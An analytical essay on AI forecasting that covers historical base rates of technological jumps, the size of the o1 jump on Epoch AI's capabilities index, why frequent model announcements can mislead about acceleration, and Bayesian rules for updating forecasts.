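AI Impacts looked for jumps where it expected to find them, collecting about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly, partly by offering a bounty and searching online for graphs that showed abrupt changes. It therefore calls its results a "loose upper bound" on how common jumps are in similar trends. The bound is loose partly because AI Impacts studied some trends only over short periods and may have missed jumps outside those periods. Grace also expects errors in the data, but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events.

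Forecasters who accept these figures still have to choose between a rate per year and a rate per data point. The average trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps per year, but 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. The choice matters for AI because the field sets records so often. Epoch AI lists 17 models that took the lead on its capabilities index (ECI) between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and June 2026. The yearly rate gives about a 0.3% chance of at least one large jump in that period, while the rate per data point gives about 21%. The yearly rate makes more sense if big ideas arrive with the passage of time, and the rate per data point makes more sense if every new model is another chance to find one.

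### Turning cases into a prior

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. After reading about each one, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. He called the discontinuity "big" in 12 of the 50 technologies (24%).

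He then guessed that a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves four in 50, or roughly 10%. For the yearly chance, he counted from 1750 or from the start of the technology, whichever came later, and left out printing because it came before 1750. The first big jump took 88 years on average, or about 1% per year. For AI he raised both numbers, by his own account without a principled method:

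| | Any technology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ever having a large, robust jump | 10% | 30% |
| Yearly chance, if it has one | 1% | 2% |
| Implied chance within ten years | about 1% | about 5.5% |

Sempere could include technologies without good data, but he relied heavily on his own judgement and admits that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many. A commenter who seems to have worked on the AI Impacts study compared the two sets of cases. AI Impacts had investigated eight of Sempere's 50 technologies, seven of which he had marked as big jumps, and had found jumps in three, all large and robust. That rate of three in seven is slightly higher than Sempere's guess of one in three, and would raise his estimate from four technologies in 50 to about five. As Sempere replied, eight cases are too few to be conclusive.

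The same commenter objected that some entries were far broader than others. Robotics covers many technologies, so it is more likely than condoms to include a jump somewhere, even if jumps in any single technology are rare. Sempere checked and found big jumps in 24% of the broad entries and 24% of the narrow ones. This is somewhat reassuring, though the groups are small. The check also doesn't settle whether "AI" is one technology or many.

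Sempere later used his count in a comment on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, part of a debate between Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how suddenly AI will advance. He wrote that his base rate for big discontinuities was much higher than the 5% that kept coming up. His 24% figure is much higher, but his estimate for large, robust jumps is only about twice the 5%.

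### Jumps that money can buy

Some of the historical jumps followed sudden increases in spending. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. A commenter on Sempere's estimate argued that forecasters should separate these jumps from sudden technical advances, because budgets are easier to predict.

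His example was GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. It had about ten times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) as the largest earlier language model, which was only a few months old. But its accuracy at predicting text seemed to follow the trend of smaller models. On this view, OpenAI had mostly spent money to get more of a known kind of progress.

The commenter then estimated how large a jump money alone could produce. An American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would have cost about $1 trillion over five years, while the largest AI projects at the time cost about $100 million. That is a ten-thousandfold increase, but computing for the largest AI systems was already on course to grow that much in just under four years. Even that jump would therefore have fallen short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

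This conclusion depends on how fast computing was ordinarily growing. If it had only been doubling every year, the same increase would have equaled about 13 years of growth. Another commenter replied that several of the jumps AI Impacts identified did come from sudden investment, and that a prominent forecast of AI timelines had mostly assumed, rather than argued, that nobody was preparing a secret project.

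### How large was the o1 jump?

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI's scores make it possible to measure this jump in the same way:

| Model | Date | ECI | 
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.9 |

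The index rose 4.2 points in the 1.27 years from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 3.3 points a year. That trend would have reached 130.8 by 12 September, when OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. o1-preview scored 5.1 points above the trend, which is about 1.5 years of progress at the earlier rate. o1-mini scored slightly higher and was about 1.8 years ahead. The full o1 followed in December with 142.7, about 3.4 years ahead of the same trend.

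These answers depend heavily on the starting point. GPT-4 was an unusually strong model that led the index for 352 days, so a trend that begins with it looks slow. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* includes older models and fits a rate of 8.3 points a year up to April 2024. The next table keeps the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview and changes only the earlier rate:

| Earlier trend | Points a year | Size of the o1-preview jump |
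|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 1.5 years |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.0 | 0.9 years |
| Epoch AI's fit, December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 | 0.5 years |
| Epoch AI's fit after April 2024 | 15.5 | 0.1 years |

The last row isn't a fair test, because the faster rate comes partly from o1-preview's own successors. It does show that the apparent jump in September 2024 now looks like an early point on a steeper trend. The third row is probably the best guide, since it uses the most data, but Epoch AI's 90% interval for that rate runs from 6 to 11 points a year, which puts the jump between about 0.3 and 0.7 years.

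Errors in the scores add further uncertainty. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4 runs from 121.4 to 133.4. If the other scores are right, the first row's jump would be 0.6 years at a GPT-4 score of 121.4 and about seven years at 129. Above 130, there would be no earlier progress to measure the jump against. The 1.5-year figure is a reasonable calculation from the central estimates, but it is not precise.

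o1-preview was far below AI Impacts' threshold on every trend in the table. It would have needed a score of about 164 to be ten years ahead of even the slowest trend. No model in Epoch AI's table through June 2026 scored above 161.3.

### What a measure in years leaves out

AI Impacts' ten-year threshold suits bridges and ships better than it suits AI. Among the models that have led the ECI since GPT-4, the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A company whose model was a year ahead of a steady trend could hold the lead for about seven times as long. That would matter a great deal to its competitors and to any government trying to respond, but AI Impacts would not count a jump of that size.

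Whether a jump matters also depends on who experiences it as sudden. One commenter on Sempere's post argued that almost any development can be made to look continuous with enough archival work. He suggested asking instead whether it was sudden for the people who had to react, and gave the example of large ships as seen from Tokugawa Japan. Specialists may follow a steady trend for years while everyone else notices it only when it crosses some threshold. This is a good objection to using the AI Impacts figures to measure how disruptive AI will be, though they remain useful for extrapolating a trend.

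The method also can't measure jumps in capabilities that start from zero. The first scooter of a new brand is an infinite jump in the number of those scooters, so AI Impacts leaves such cases out. It argues that if a new capability is important, some broader measure that people already track should jump too. This works for transport, where a new vehicle competes with old ones on speed and cost, but less well for AI's solutions to famous mathematical problems. The broader measure there might be the number of Millennium Problems solved by anyone, but only one was solved in the first 26 years, which is too few to extrapolate a useful rate from.

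### Would AI jump near human level?

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) argues that a large jump near human-level AI is unlikely. Large jumps are rare across technologies, so a forecaster needs a special reason to expect one at that point. AI Impacts finds the usual reasons weak but calls the question open.

One proposed reason to expect a large jump in AI is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm, so that whoever finds it makes enormous progress in one step. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things and large jumps are still rare. Another proposed reason is that a company could run a vast number of copies of the first human-level system. But those copies would replace copies of a slightly worse system, so there would be a jump only if the first human-level system was already a large improvement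 on the one before it.

A third argument is that small technical improvements may be hugely valuable once AI becomes slightly better than people. AI Impacts replies with an example about guns. Suppose a gun that fires bullets at 500 metres a second is worth a hundred times as much as one that is slightly slower. Manufacturers will then spend up to a hundred times as much to reach that speed early. Bullet speed may jump, but value for money won't, because buyers will pay so much more for the faster gun.

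The argument about payoffs assumes that developers can foresee the payoff. Grace notes that scientists seem not to have realised nuclear weapons were possible until they were already worth pursuing on a huge scale. An AI company that stumbled on a much better training method could be in the same position. However, even nuclear weapons were not an obvious jump in value for money, which supports AI Impacts' view.

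The evidence for a low base rate has also weakened. When AI Impacts first made the argument, it had verified about five jumps of more than ten years. It later counted 88, and in 2020 Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. A low prior is still reasonable, but AI Impacts called it "extremely low", which now seems too strong.

Another reply is that humans are far more capable than chimpanzees at science and technology, although little evolutionary time separates them. AI Impacts answers that evolution wasn't selecting for those abilities. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* makes the same point with the example of a contributor whose years of physics let him learn abstract algebra quickly. His ability at algebra jumped, although his ability at physics hadn't. This explains the jump but doesn't make a similar one in AI less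 likely, because AI developers don't train directly for every ability that matters, and some abilities could appear suddenly as a by-product of others.

The most important reply concerns AI that speeds up AI research. AI Impacts pointed out that feedback loops are common but rarely grow fast enough to dominate, and said it knew of no strong reason to expect an exception here. It said that quantitative models showing very fast growth would make the argument strong. But it also acknowledged that such a loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. If the rate of progress rose by half every year, each year's result would be only half a year ahead of what the previous year's rate would have predicted, so no single jump would come near the ten-year threshold. But after six years, progress would be more than eleven times as fast as at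 the start.

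## Do more frequent announcements mean faster progress?

If AI progress can speed up without a large jump, forecasters might look for the change in how often announcements arrive. By that measure, progress looked fast in early 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos followed two months later. Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this "feels like an acceleration", but explained why it might not be one.

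The number of announcements depends partly on the rate of progress, but also on how many companies are competing, how testers score the results and what the companies choose to publish. A change in any of these last three can make announcements more frequent while progress stays steady.

### More developers and shorter release cycles

Suppose AI capability rises by a steady 15 index points a year, and every new model is as good as the technology allows when it is released. In one scenario, a single developer releases a model every six months. In another, five developers each release a model every two months, with all the release dates evenly spaced.

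| | One developer | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Releases a year | 2 | 30 |
| Gain over the previous best model | 7.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Time each model leads | 26 weeks | 12 days |
| Total gain in a year | 15 points | 15 points |

The second world has fifteen times as many records but the same amount of progress. If one of the five developers were two weeks behind the others, it would never set a record but would still make six announcements a year.

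Switching from a release every six months to one every 12 days does raise the public frontier, but only once. The best public model is on average 3.75 points behind what the technology allows on the six-month schedule, and a quarter of a point behind on the 12-day schedule. If the industry made that change over one year, the best public model would gain about 18.5 points that year and then go back to gaining 15 a year. Outsiders would correctly measure an acceleration in public models, but the technology would have kept improving at the same rate.

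More models also mean more lucky scores. Suppose five equally good models take the same tests, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. People who follow records look only at the highest score, which will be about 2.3 points too high on average. That equals about eight weeks of progress at 15 points a year.

The real record resembles the crowded world. After GPT-4's year at the top of the ECI, the lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, with a median tenure of about seven weeks. Epoch AI lists o1's 98 days as the longest lead since GPT-4's. Tenures became about seven times shorter, but Epoch AI's fitted rate of progress slightly less than doubled, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 was unusually strong for its time, but most of the extra turnover seems to come from competition. The Decoder's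 *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives a similar interpretation, that jumps are now faster but smaller.

Many of these lead changes are also too small to show that the new leader is more capable. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro the index rose 35.5 points, an average of about 2 points per change of leader, while the uncertainty interval for a single recent model is more than 10 points wide. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new leader and sometimes recalculates old scores. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place, with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. In the table that Epoch AI published with its analysis of the leads, GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.3 points and Fable 5 has 161.0, so Fable 5 no longer counts as a new leader.

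A forecaster who follows one company can also mistake catching up for acceleration. Between Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic's best score rose 11.4 points, or 21 a year. Over the same period, the best score from any company rose 7.9 points, or just under 15 a year. The rates differ because Opus 4.5 started almost 4 points behind the leader and Fable 5 ended level with it. In the spring, Todd had listed catching up among the likelier explanations for Mythos. He also suggested that Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in training compute, which would bring capabilities forward but couldn't continue at that pace.

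### Scores that climb an S-curve

Steady progress can also produce a burst of striking benchmark results. Suppose a benchmark's scores follow the S-shaped curve behind the ECI, with a slope s of 0.3 per index point, and capability again rises by 15 points a year:

| Month | Score | Gain over the previous four months |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1% | 1 point |
| 0 | 5% | 4 points |
| 4 | 19% | 14 points |
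| 8 | 51% | 32 points |
| 12 | 83% | 31 points |
| 16 | 95% | 13 points |
| 20 | 99% | 3 points |

The score takes about 16 months to rise from 5% to 95%. Someone who watched only this benchmark would conclude that progress was negligible, then explosive, then stalled, although the underlying rate never changed. With many benchmarks of different difficulty, one is nearly always in the steep part of its curve, and the headlines are about that one.

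Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest section of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, rose most steeply in 2026. When Epoch AI launched it on 11 July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026, 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), which notes that the figure is OpenAI's own.

On the curve above, going from 5% to 97.6% takes 22 index points, or nearly 18 months. Doing it in 14 months would require 19 points a year instead of 15. But a slightly steeper slope of 0.38 would also give 14 months without any acceleration, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Scores near the top are also very sensitive to single problems. Epoch AI keeps 41 of the problems private, and solving 40 of them gives a score of 97.6%. If a model solved 39 instead, the implied gain in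 capability would shrink by about two months of progress.

The problems also changed partway through. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If all 19 faults had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect model could have scored only 62% on the old set. The real ceiling was probably higher, since some corrections may have been minor. The last column below gives the score expected from steady progress at 15 points a year with a slope of 0.3, starting from 5% at launch.

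| Model | Released | Problem set | Score | Steady curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | July 2025 | Original | about 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Original | 31% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Original | 38% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Revised | 90.2% | 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Revised | 97.6% | 90% |

The best score was below the curve in March and above it in June, as one would expect if faulty problems had been holding scores down. The rise from 38% to 90% in three months therefore reflects both real progress and repairs to the test. Testing conditions also varied. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that its staff ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because their usual software kept timing out.

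OpenAI's access to some of the problems doesn't seem to explain its models' rising scores. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see and 50% of the 20 that it couldn't. For GPT-5.4 Pro the figures were 25% and 55%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Memorisation would have produced the opposite pattern. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but Astra's solution was close to his own.

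Epoch AI suggested at launch that some Tier 4 problems might resist AI for decades, so the result is a surprise about the level of capability. It is weaker evidence about the rate of progress, because a forecaster who assumed steady progress and a narrow range of difficulty among the problems would have expected a similar result.

The same model scored much lower on a harder test. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty and gave five AI systems $300 per problem. Astra solved two (3%), and the other four systems solved none. If the slope were again 0.3, about nine more months of steady progress would raise the score to 50%, and journalists could again report an explosion. But unsolved problems probably vary more in difficulty than Tier 4 problems do, so the rise may be slower.

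### Long tasks hide gains until late

Many useful tasks have several steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. If a model completes each step with probability p, independently of the others, it completes all n steps with probability pⁿ. For a task with 32 steps:

| Reliability per step | One step | 8 steps | 32 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 43% | 3% | about 7 steps |
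| 95% | 95% | 66% | 19% | about 14 steps |
| 98% | 98% | 85% | 52% | about 34 steps |
| 99% | 99% | 92% | 73% | about 69 steps |

Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 98% looks modest on a test of single steps, but it raises the completion rate for the whole task from about 3% to 52%. A company that tested only the whole task could announce that its model had suddenly learned to do it. The last column also suggests one reason time horizons tend to double. Each time the error rate per step halves, the length of task that the model completes 50% of the time roughly doubles.

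Real errors aren't independent, since a model may notice a mistake and repair it, or fail repeatedly for a single reason. And the arithmetic can't turn a trivial gain into a complete reversal. In the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. Assume Sol had 12 runs. Its true success rate could then have been as high as 22%, and Astra's as low as 76%, with at least a 5% chance of each result. Even on those assumptions, the error rate per step must have fallen more than fivefold if the task has at least seven steps, and more than threefold if it has fewer. Going from 90% to 98% is a fivefold fall, so the leap exaggerated a gain that was already large. (If a single hard step caused all of Sol's failures, Astra may have needed to improve only at that step.)

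Researchers argued about this effect in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not predict it. In one of their examples, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems, and scores rose sharply at that size.

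Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that scoring rules caused most of these leaps. An answer to a sum counts as correct only if every digit is right, so a model must get several steps right to score at all. When they instead measured how close the answers were, GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. They found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

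Later work suggests that each side was partly right, in that some leaps are real but forecasters can sometimes predict them with better measurements. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) reports that on some tasks models do no better than guessing until their general error at predicting text falls below a threshold, even under smoother scoring rules. For *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues trained weaker models directly on such tasks. This made the leap appear earlier, and in some cases they could predict when models trained with up to four times as much computing would make the leap.

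The all-or-nothing score may still matter most in practice, because a customer who needs working software gets little from a program that is 90% finished. Users therefore experience a sudden change, though forecasters may be looking at the result of years of steady improvement.

### What developers choose to announce

Developers publish what worked and rarely list the attempts that failed, so outsiders have what Adamczewski and Bloom call "a numerator without a denominator". OpenAI's ten mathematical results of August 2026 are typical. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000 at Sol's prices. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had also tried other major problems and failed, though it hadn't spent much on each. Brown didn't say how many problems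 it had failed to solve.

A capability may also arrive long before it is announced. After OpenAI published its ten results, people got two older models, Sol and Fable, to prove one of them (the existence of "non-sofic" groups) in an ordinary chat window. Knowing that a proof exists is a valuable hint, so this doesn't establish that the older models would have found it without it. But the August results came at least partly from somebody asking the question. If models can already solve many problems that nobody has given them, a lab can produce a burst of discoveries just by giving them those problems.

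Counts of results can be misleading as well. The Google DeepMind agent credited with solving nine open Erdős problems in May had resolved nine formal statements from seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom consider four of those seven unambiguously resolved. Bloom also writes that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and forgotten until his website made them popular, and that familiar techniques with small changes were enough to solve them. He exempts three problems that were already famous in their field, including the unit distance conjecture. Solving thirty obscure problems with familiar techniques might be weaker evidence of new ability than solving one of these famous ones.

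Reporters then select again from what the companies publish. Suppose 40 benchmarks each rise by an average of 5 points in a quarter, varying independently with a standard deviation of 5 points. Even in an ordinary quarter, the benchmark that rises most will gain about 16 points, roughly three times the average. Reporters will write about that benchmark, and next quarter they will write about a different one.

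### When faster progress does produce more announcements

More frequent announcements are still some evidence of faster progress, because faster progress would also increase their number. Suppose five developers each release a model whenever it scores 3 points higher than their last one. If each developer gains 15 points a year, they make 25 releases a year in total, and if each gains 30, they make 50. The number of releases is then a good measure of the rate of progress. If developers instead release on a fixed schedule, the number doesn't depend on the rate, and acceleration appears only as larger gains per release. Real companies do some of both, so a forecaster has to consider the number of releases and the size of the gains together.

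Announcements can also understate the pace of progress, because companies hold models back. Suppose a company's internal progress doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, while the delay between finishing a model and releasing it grows from nothing to six months. At the end of that year, its best internal model has gained 30 points, but its newest public model, finished at mid-year, has gained only 15. Outsiders see the same 15 points a year as before and miss the acceleration. If the company later releases the models it held back, outsiders will see a sudden jump from progress made months earlier.

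Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on three recent internal models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models finished training between July and October, and none was public when METR reported in November. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi argues that someone with only the public models could have explained the scores as a one-time jump at Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress, and that the internal models rule this out.

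Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar point in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside the labs. He has an interest in defending his company's secrecy, but the evidence supports him on this point.

### Which features of a stream carry information

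The rate of gain is much more informative than the number of gains. Measuring it requires a single scale, the same kind of model at the start and end, and a long enough period. Rates of 15 and 20 points a year differ by only 1.25 points after a quarter, which is less than the average gain when a new model takes the lead on the ECI. After two years they differ by 10 points, about the width of one model's uncertainty interval. Some errors affect all models alike and cancel out in a comparison, so a forecaster may not have to wait that long, but three months of exciting releases can't show whether progress has sped up.

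The measured rate of progress also depends on which models are compared. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the score rose 8.6 points in eight and a half months, or 12 a year, though GPT-5.1, released in between, scored slightly below GPT-5. The Pro versions, which use more computing power, gained 10.8 points in six and a half months, or 20 a year. Both calculations use one company's models and the same index, so an advocate of either view could pick the one that supports it.

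Gains across many tests of different kinds and difficulties are more informative than a gain on one, because a company can train for a single popular benchmark, and any single benchmark may be in the steep part of its curve. But the tests have to be independent. Todd compared an estimate that Mythos was on trend on Epoch AI's index with Anthropic's own index, on which Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. A reader pointed out that both used Anthropic's data, which someone had converted to Epoch AI's scale for the first estimate, so the two figures could not confirm or contradict each other as independent measurements could.

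Comparing results with forecasts made beforehand avoids most of the selection described above, because neither the company nor the reader can choose the measure after seeing the result. FrontierMath Erdős makes this possible for mathematics, since its 68 problems, budget and harness are public and forecasters can now predict the next model's score. Before METR published a time horizon for Mythos, Todd wrote that the model's 80% horizon should be around six hours if the apparent leap was real, and named this as a key figure to watch. METR's figure was just over three hours, almost one doubling short of that. It was still about twice the previous record, so Mythos was a substantial advance, but less than the six months of progress in two months that Anthropic's index had suggested.

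## How much should a surprise, or a run of surprises, change a forecast?

A record result can be evidence against fast progress. Mythos's time horizon was a record, but it fell so far short of Todd's figure for a real leap that anyone who believed in the leap should have become less confident. How much a forecast should change depends on what each hypothesis about the rate of progress predicted beforehand.

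### One record, three growth rates

Suppose a forecaster thinks a capability index grows by 10, 15 or 30 points a year, with credences of 25%, 50% and 25%. Over six months these rates predict gains of 5, 7.5 and 15 points. Measured gains also contain noise, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The likelihood of a measured gain under each hypothesis is then proportional to:

exp(−(measured gain − predicted gain)² / (2 × 4²))

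Now a new model sets a record 8 points above the best score from six months earlier. The forecaster multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the three results so they add up to 100%. The last column repeats the calculation for a gain of 14 points.

| Growth a year | Predicted gain | Prior | Likelihood of an 8-point gain | Credence after 8 points | Credence after 14 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
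| 10 points | 5 | 25% | 0.75 | 26% | 5% |
| 15 points | 7.5 | 50% | 0.99 | 67% | 34% |
| 30 points | 15 | 25% | 0.22 | 7% | 61% |

The 8-point record cuts the credence in fast growth from 25% to 7%, because fast growth would probably have produced a much larger gain. The chance of gaining another 60 points within two years falls by the same amount, since only fast growth would produce that gain in two years. But the chance of gaining them within four years falls only from 75% to 74%.

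A gain above the forecast can still lower the expected growth rate. The forecaster expected an average gain of 8.75 points, but a gain of 10 reduces the credence in fast growth from 25% to 18% and the expected growth rate from 17.5 points a year to 16.8. This happens because the possibility of fast growth had raised the average to 8.75, and 10 points is still well short of what fast growth predicts. In this example, the gain has to reach nearly 11 points to raise the credence in fast growth.

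Noise matters as much as the size of the gain. If the noise had a standard deviation of 8 points instead of 4, a 14-point gain would raise the credence in fast growth from 25% to only 34%, rather than 61%. An announced score warrants an even smaller update because it is unverified.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Redwood Research concluded that AGI before 2029 had become substantially less likely. There had been fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by the time OpenAI released GPT-5. Progress was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not that fast. The year's results also made a fast doubling time more trustworthy, which could raise the chance of fully automated AI research by 2033, but Redwood Research judged that the disappointing evidence outweighed this. Most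 of the update came from the whole year's evidence, and GPT-5 was just the occasion for writing it down.

### The Olympiad odds

Forecasters rarely write down beforehand how they would react to a surprise, but Christiano did in 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He had given an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagreed with him about how suddenly AI would advance, had given at least 16%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that a prediction market on the question should resolve to yes.

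The gold was a surprise of 3.6 bits under Christiano's forecast of 8% and 2.6 bits under Yudkowsky's, taking his figure as exactly 16%. The difference of 1 bit is a likelihood ratio of 2 in Yudkowsky's favor. If no AI had won gold, the evidence would have favored Christiano by only about an eighth of a bit, because he gave that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky gave it 84%.

If an observer had trusted both men equally, a factor of 2 would shift that trust from 50–50 to 67–33. Christiano first suggested roughly this, then withdrew it as a recommendation when a commenter objected that a factor of about 1.05 would be more reasonable. The factor of 2 compares one number from each man, reached after at most a few hours' thought. It would apply to their general views of AI only if those views had determined the numbers, but Christiano called his own an intuition about a field he had never worked in.

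He also said that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Those changes imply likelihood ratios of about 2 and 2.3, so a surprise of 3.6 bits would give only 1.0 to 1.2 bits of evidence on the questions he cared about most. He thought a silver or bronze medal much more likely than a gold, so neither would change these figures. He expected to learn little about extrapolating trends, since automated theorem proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate.

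This is a good model for other forecasters. The numbers are rough, but he chose them before he knew the result, so he couldn't shrink the update to protect his earlier view or inflate it out of excitement.

### What a forecaster can expect to believe later

Christiano's plan also commits him to an update if no AI wins gold. His 25% for 2040 has to equal the average of the credences he might hold later, weighted by how likely he is to end up at each one. He gave an 8% chance to a gold that would take him to 40%, so the other 92% has to take him to about 23.7%:

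0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 23.7% = 25%

A forecaster who expects, on average, to be more confident next year should be more confident today. This rule is called conservation of expected evidence. It implies that if one outcome would raise a credence, the opposite outcome must lower it, and the less likely outcome must change it more.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith derives bounds from this rule. A forecaster should give at most a 50% chance to their credence ever doubling, at most a 10% chance to its rising tenfold, and in general at most a 1/x chance to its reaching x times its current value. Suppose someone at 20% thinks there is a 60% chance they will later be at 40%. Even if their credence falls to zero in every other case, their average future credence is 0.6 × 40%, or 24%, so 20% was too low. The same limit applies to the probability that something won't happen. Someone who is 90% sure of a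 milestone should give at most a 50% chance to ever dropping to 80%, because that would double their 10% credence that the milestone won't happen.

These bounds are a useful check on people who find every new model impressive. If five announcements in a row each multiply a forecaster's credence in some early date by 1.5, it grows by a factor of 7.6, for example from 10% to 76%. The forecaster should have given a rise that large at most a 13% chance beforehand. Either events were unusual, the starting credence was too low, or the updates were too large.

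When the starting credence was too low, the remedy is to replace it. The bounds apply to beliefs that already take account of everything the forecaster knows, but many published probabilities come from a few minutes' thought. A forecaster who holds back a justified correction to look consistent makes a second error.

### Updating "all the way"

Conservation of expected evidence requires the possible updates to a credence to average zero, weighted by their probability. It therefore permits many likely small rises if an unlikely large fall balances them. Critics often tell someone whose credence has drifted in one direction for years to "update all the way" to the end of the trend. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”*, a forum post, traces this advice to a misreading of the rule.

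Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will reach some milestone in four years unless progress stalls, and puts the chance of a stall at 15% each year. Their credence in the milestone starts at 0.85⁴, or 52%, and rises after each year without a stall, to 61%, 72%, 85% and finally 100%. Each increase was likely, but starting at 100% would have been a mistake, because there was a 48% chance that a stall would send the credence to zero.

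Deadlines cause the reverse pattern. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each of the next five years, the chance that it happens before the deadline starts at 41%. Each year without the event lowers that chance, to 34%, 27%, 19% and 10%. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, says that this skew is typical of questions about whether something will happen by a given date, and that good forecasting platforms commonly show such steady movements.

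It is sometimes right to update all the way at once. A forecaster may doubt an early date only because they believe, for example, that language models can't learn mathematics. Once a model clearly does, the reason for the doubt is gone, and giving it up a few percentage points at a time would be stubborn. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a gradual update is stubborn or rational, because few people publish the reasoning behind their probabilities.

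One commenter on the post gave some of the reasons for a long drift in his forecast. His median date had moved from about 2050 to between 2030 and 2035, and most of his large updates had been towards earlier dates. He had initially given a 30% chance that the trend in language models would not continue. Ruling out a 30% possibility multiplies the probability of everything else by 1/0.7, or about 1.4, so the trend's continuation justified only part of the shift. He listed several other causes, including that he had stopped deferring to other people's forecasts.

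A steady drift in someone's forecast can also mean that they have already moved too far. Another commenter describes hearing one person after another announce that they now believe some technical claim. Each announcement is a little evidence, but they may all rest on the same original finding. A listener who updates on each one can overshoot, and should then go back rather than extrapolate. Overshooting seems a serious risk with AI timelines, because dozens of people may publish earlier dates within days of the same model release.

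### A test for moving too much

Augenblick and Rabin (2019) show in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that a rational forecaster's expected belief movement equals the expected fall in their uncertainty. Here, movement is the sum of the squared changes in a credence p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

The proof takes one line of algebra. If a credence goes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is:

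(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

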